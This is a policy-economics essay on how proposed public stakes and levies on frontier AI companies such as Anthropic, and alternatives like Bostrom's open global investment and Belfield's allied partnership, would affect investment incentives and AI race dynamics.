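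This works only if investors believe the government will not do it again. Britain's 2022 levy on oil and gas profits began at 25 per cent and was due to end in 2025. By late 2024 ministers had raised the rate to 38 per cent and extended the levy to 2030. An investor who had planned a North Sea project around the original terms would have underestimated both the rate and how long it would apply.

Investors allow for a levy they fear in the same way as one already imposed. If investors in the $260 billion project see a one in ten chance that the state will take half of the company after it succeeds, they expect to keep 95 per cent, worth $123.5 billion, just as they would if the state were certain to take 5 per cent. At one in five, they expect to keep 90 per cent, worth $117 billion, and they refuse to fund the project even though the government has taken nothing.

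AI companies cannot easily ignore such fears because they keep returning to investors for money. Sanders's bill would not be a one-off levy, since it also claims half of each later issue of shares. A one-off levy could take a fixed number of new shares, based on the company's value at a past date, and exempt everything the company raised afterwards. Later investors would then pay a price that already reflected the fund's holding.

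### Staff, thresholds and moves abroad

The people who build AI models are also investors, because companies pay them partly in shares. A levy on shares they already own takes some of their pay for past work and may anger them, but it gives them little reason to work elsewhere. If the levy also covers shares they have yet to receive, it cuts their future pay. An engineer due $10 million of shares over the next four years would lose $5 million to a 50 per cent levy, and could recover the loss by joining a company that the levy did not cover.

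The employer could make up the difference with new shares or cash. Under the bill, a company that gave an engineer $2 million of new shares would have to issue another $2 million to the fund, so other owners would bear a cost of $4 million. Paying cash would avoid this but use up money that the company needs for computing. The listing has done little to free Anthropic's staff from this risk because, as NPR reports, staff who were not founders could sell no more than 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day.

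A levy that starts at a threshold also gives smaller companies a reason to stay below it. French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusually large number of French companies have just under 50.

Sanders's bill would apply once a company's yearly AI sales reached $200 million. If a company's value rose in step with its sales, its owners would be better off staying at $199 million in sales than growing to anything under about $400 million. This would matter little to a company like Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew about eightyfold between the start of 2025 and October 2026, according to Chong, but it would matter to a specialist that makes medical models and grows by 20 per cent a year. To stay below the threshold, such a company might license its technology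 to a bigger one instead of selling it directly.

Even if a project's expected return at home exceeds $120 billion, investors may earn more abroad. With a $600 billion payoff, a 50 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent public stake, American investors expect $150 billion. Suppose they could start the laboratory in London or Singapore with no public stake, but with a lower chance of success because chips and researchers are harder to get there. They would do better abroad if that chance were above 25 per cent. If the public stake at home were only 5 per cent, they would gain by moving only if the chance abroad were above 47.5 per cent, so even a small disadvantage abroad would keep the project in the United States.

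A tax on sales to American customers would reach a laboratory wherever it was based. The United States also has some control over who gets the best chips, though using that control to protect a tax would annoy the allies who help make the chips.

### What research on state ownership has found

Decades of economic research have found that private companies usually outperform state-owned ones. *From State to Market*, a 2001 review of the evidence by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, concluded that private companies are more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones, and that companies generally improve after a government sells them. However, governments do not choose at random which companies to sell, and many of the companies in these studies were old industrial firms or monopolies. In 2020 the International Monetary Fund reported a similar gap across about a million companies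 in 109 countries. State-owned companies were on average a third less productive, although they did much better in countries with little corruption.

Most proposals for AI would create mixed ownership, so research on mixed companies is more relevant. In 1989 Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. Mixed companies performed worse than private ones, and no better than companies the state owned outright. Boardman and Vining suggested that conflict between public and private owners might be the reason.

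In 2015, Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and Megginson published a study of about a thousand purchases of listed shares by sovereign wealth funds. Share prices rose when a fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. Over the next three years, the companies' return on assets and sales growth both fell. The discount relative to private purchases was larger where the fund took a seat on the board, and where a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. This suggests that investors mind political influence more than public ownership itself.

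A field experiment in China supports that reading. Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked private fund managers to rate invented profiles of possible investors. The managers knew their answers would determine which real investors they met. On average they preferred investors without government ties, and the managers with the best records disliked those ties most. Interference in decisions seemed to be the main reason. An American fund would operate under different courts and a different party system, but *Slaughter* has given presidents more control over whoever votes its shares.

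Minority stakes have also helped companies. Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio followed 296 listed Brazilian companies from 1995 to 2003. Those in which the national development bank bought a minority stake earned higher returns on assets, and those with good projects but little cash also invested more. The benefit shrank as Brazil's financial markets developed and companies could raise money elsewhere. Intel in 2025 resembled these companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not, because private investors compete to fund them.

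Public ownership can also raise the return that private lenders demand. In 2015 Ginka Borisova and three colleagues reported that, among listed companies from 43 countries, those with government shareholders generally paid more to borrow, except in financial crises, when lenders expected a rescue. In the worked example, an increase in the required return from 20 to 25 per cent would raise the amount investors must expect to get back from $120 billion to $125 billion. The $260 billion project could then no longer give away even a 5 per cent stake and still attract their investment.

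### What Intel's and Anthropic's investors did

Intel's share price is a poor test of public ownership. The shares rose by about 5 per cent on the day of the deal, but the whole market rose that day, and investors had reason to welcome cash for a company that was short of it. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's holding at about $61 billion at the record close of 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, which was still more than two and a half times what the government had paid.

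Government ownership doesn't seem to have had much to do with either the rise or the fall in Intel's share price. On 30 October the shares lost almost 29 per cent after the company forecast weak sales and blamed a slowdown in personal computers. Its rival AMD, which the government does not part-own, fell by nearly 11 per cent the same day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The government also has no seat on Intel's board, so the case provides little evidence about what active public owners would do.

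Anthropic tests whether investors will pay for shares in a company they cannot control. The trust elects most of its board, and the founders hold most of the general vote. In June Axios suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the shares. The company warned in a filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that its structure could lead to decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock".

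Few investors seem to have worried. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but they asked him little about governance, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, a reprinted New York Times article. One technology investor told the paper, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and has long criticised founders' special votes, said it would wait and see. But New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

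Anthropic then sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78. By 24 November the shares had lost their first-day gain and closed at $81.91. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blamed a wider sell-off in AI shares and the large number of new ones the market had to absorb.

Even a substantial governance discount would have cost Anthropic little in the offering. If the shares would have fetched 10 per cent more without the trust and the founders' votes, the company could have raised the same money with about 89 million fewer shares, roughly 0.5 per cent of the company. Giving the public a free 5 per cent stake would have cost Anthropic's owners about ten times as much. Outside control therefore looks much cheaper than a levy, at least for a company whose shares are in high demand.

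The high price may also mean that investors do not expect the trust to interfere. A trust that can delay a model affects the payoff in the investor's condition. If investors expected delays to cut the $260 billion payoff by a tenth, their even chance would be worth $117 billion and they would not fund the project. Anthropic's buyers either expected an enormous payoff or did not expect the trust to get in the way. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the Times that the trust's power had been "watered down" before the listing, because a board committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of its four appointments. Investors' calm suggests that the trust does little to deter investment, but it also raises a slight worry that the trust is weak.

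### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model built around keeping investors confident. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, with shares that people and governments all over the world could buy. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product. In return it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

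In Bostrom's example, AGI Corp has three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share but have equal claims on profit. Anyone can buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI can buy the second. The company allocates the third to founders and other key parties. A foreign country might hold up to 20 per cent.

Politicians can break their promises, so the model adds ways to make seizure difficult. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its AI models abroad, as oil companies protect themselves in unstable countries. Governments could write the protections into treaties. A more unusual option is for data centres to run only while enough countries keep sending them coded signals, so that two-thirds of the group could shut them down but no single foreign government could.

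In the investor's condition, a promise of no confiscatory taxes reduces the fear of a future levy. Cutting the perceived chance of losing half of the company from one in five to one in ten raises the smaller project's value from $117 billion to $123.5 billion, which is enough for it to go ahead. But the promise would also rule out a Sanders-style levy, so a government has to choose between them. A later Congress could also repeal the promise, which is why Bostrom wants the treaties and the data centres abroad. The data centres add a risk of their own, since each foreign copy of a model is another target for thieves.

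Bostrom also argues on grounds of fairness that a project owned by the American state would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everybody owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. A nationalised project scores about 0.96 for the world, even if all Americans share it equally, while present ownership of company shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

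That is a fair objection to calling nationalisation a gift to humanity, but the gap is narrow and both figures indicate extreme inequality. It would not persuade an American who owns no shares, who would receive an equal part of a national project but nothing directly from open investment. Bostrom adds, though, that governments would still tax the companies' profits and could spend the money on everyone.

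The AGI Corp model's main political protection is that powerful people in many countries have a financial reason to defend the company. But a senator, a foreign prince or a pension fund with shares that would lead them to fight a seizure would probably also fight a safety rule that delayed the company's work by six months. The model needs a regulator that can resist the company's investors, but it includes no explanation of where one would come from.

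By November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Anthropic, and Singapore's state fund already owned about 1 per cent of the company. But ordinary shareholders got income with little say in how the company was run. Bostrom wanted votes spread widely too, partly so that rival countries would feel less need to build AGI themselves.

### A public-private partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies jointly pay for the largest training runs. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allied governments share the programme's cost, and the countries that contribute more get better access.

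Belfield rejects nationalisation partly because it would be expensive and bring lawsuits, and partly because the government would need the companies' willing help. Their executives hold much of their wealth in shares, and could still profit under a partnership. The partners would start with a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. If the pilot worked, they would build larger clusters, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and finally use the partnership to negotiate with rivals such as China.

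Belfield ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements. Belfield argues that companies cut corners because they fear competitors and running out of cash, and that a single national project frightens other countries. Governments sharing a project would find it harder to misuse a model in secret, though Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions.

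The argument that AI companies would need state funding has held up less well. In 2024 Belfield expected that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one cluster would mean "betting the company", and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state. Two years later Anthropic alone had cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion, most of which it could not cancel, according to thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus. Governments can now offer companies more through land, permits, electricity and protection from spies than through cash.

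That protection could itself put off investors. Defending models against other states might mean vetting employees' finances and private lives, restricting their travel and making them work in windowless rooms. Belfield concedes that this would hurt recruitment and slow research. Suppose governments pay 40 per cent of the $100 billion and take 40 per cent of the payoff. Private partners put in the other $60 billion, will invest only if they expect at least $72 billion back, and initially expect $78 billion. If the restrictions cut the chance of success from 50 to 45 per cent, the partners expect only $70.2 billion and withdraw, even though the government has paid in full for its share.

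Companies outside Belfield's partnership would face a greater risk. Joining would be voluntary at first, but in the later stages chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Refusing to join would then be ruinous, and investors in an independent laboratory would lose most of their payoff even though nobody had taken their shares.

### The case for slower investment

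All of this assumes that losing investment is bad. Many people in the industry think companies are investing too much, too fast, because each fears that a competitor will beat it. Sam Altman said at a conference in late 2026 that the "race dynamic" between AI developers was bad and called for more caution, NPR reported. Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in a September essay. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports both the essay and a finding by the research group Model Evaluation and Threat Research that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly with the help of AI.

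Rivalry can waste money even when nothing dangerous happens. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $220 billion, which will go entirely to whichever gets there first. Each can spend $100 billion for an even chance of winning, which is worth $110 billion, so both do. Together they spend $200 billion on a market that one could have won for $100 billion. If the public took a free 10 per cent stake in each company, each one's expected payoff would fall to $99 billion, and one would drop out. The other, now sure to win, would expect $198 billion and continue. This would save $100 billion of duplicated spending and leave the public with a stake worth $22 billion.

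In practice the second company's work is rarely pure waste, because it may find a better method or force down prices. The argument from safety does not depend on waste. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fewer the winner takes, the likelier a disaster. If the teams know each other's strength, the leader takes

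precautions (as a share of the full amount) = lead ÷ enmity

The leading team's lead is measured against the delay that full precautions would cause. Enmity is 0 for a team that would be just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If full precautions would delay the leader by ten months and it is two months ahead, it can take a fifth of them when enmity is 1 and two-fifths when enmity is one half. Adding teams often makes the outcome more dangerous.

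Ownership affects both enmity between companies and the size of the leader's lead. A company that owned part of its rival would lose less if the rival won, so enmity would fall, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for letting competing countries invest. A levy that drove out the second-placed company would increase the leader's lead. Bostrom takes no side on whether one AGI company is better than several. He observes that competition suits an ordinary technology, but a technology that might escape control calls for a developer that is able to pause. A sole developer would also have more power than any company should be trusted with.

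A public stake is a poor way to slow a race, however, because it affects careful and reckless companies alike. Suppose two laboratories are each considering the $260 billion project, and the careful one plans to spend an extra $6 billion on testing. It must expect at least $127.2 billion to go ahead, and without a public stake it expects $130 billion. A free 5 per cent stake reduces that to $123.5 billion, so the careful laboratory drops the project while the reckless one, which needs only $120 billion, goes ahead. A tax credit for verified safety work could reverse this, if inspectors could tell safety work from ordinary research.

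The levy would also be slow to affect the leaders. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand in June 2026 and raised more than $100 billion in November, so it could train several models before it needed new investors. By then newcomers might have failed to raise their first billion. According to thezvi, the prospectus indicates that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless its models help to build their successors. No plausible public stake would change these incentives, but a limit on how quickly any company may train or release more powerful models would, provided that it covered foreign competitors or that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.
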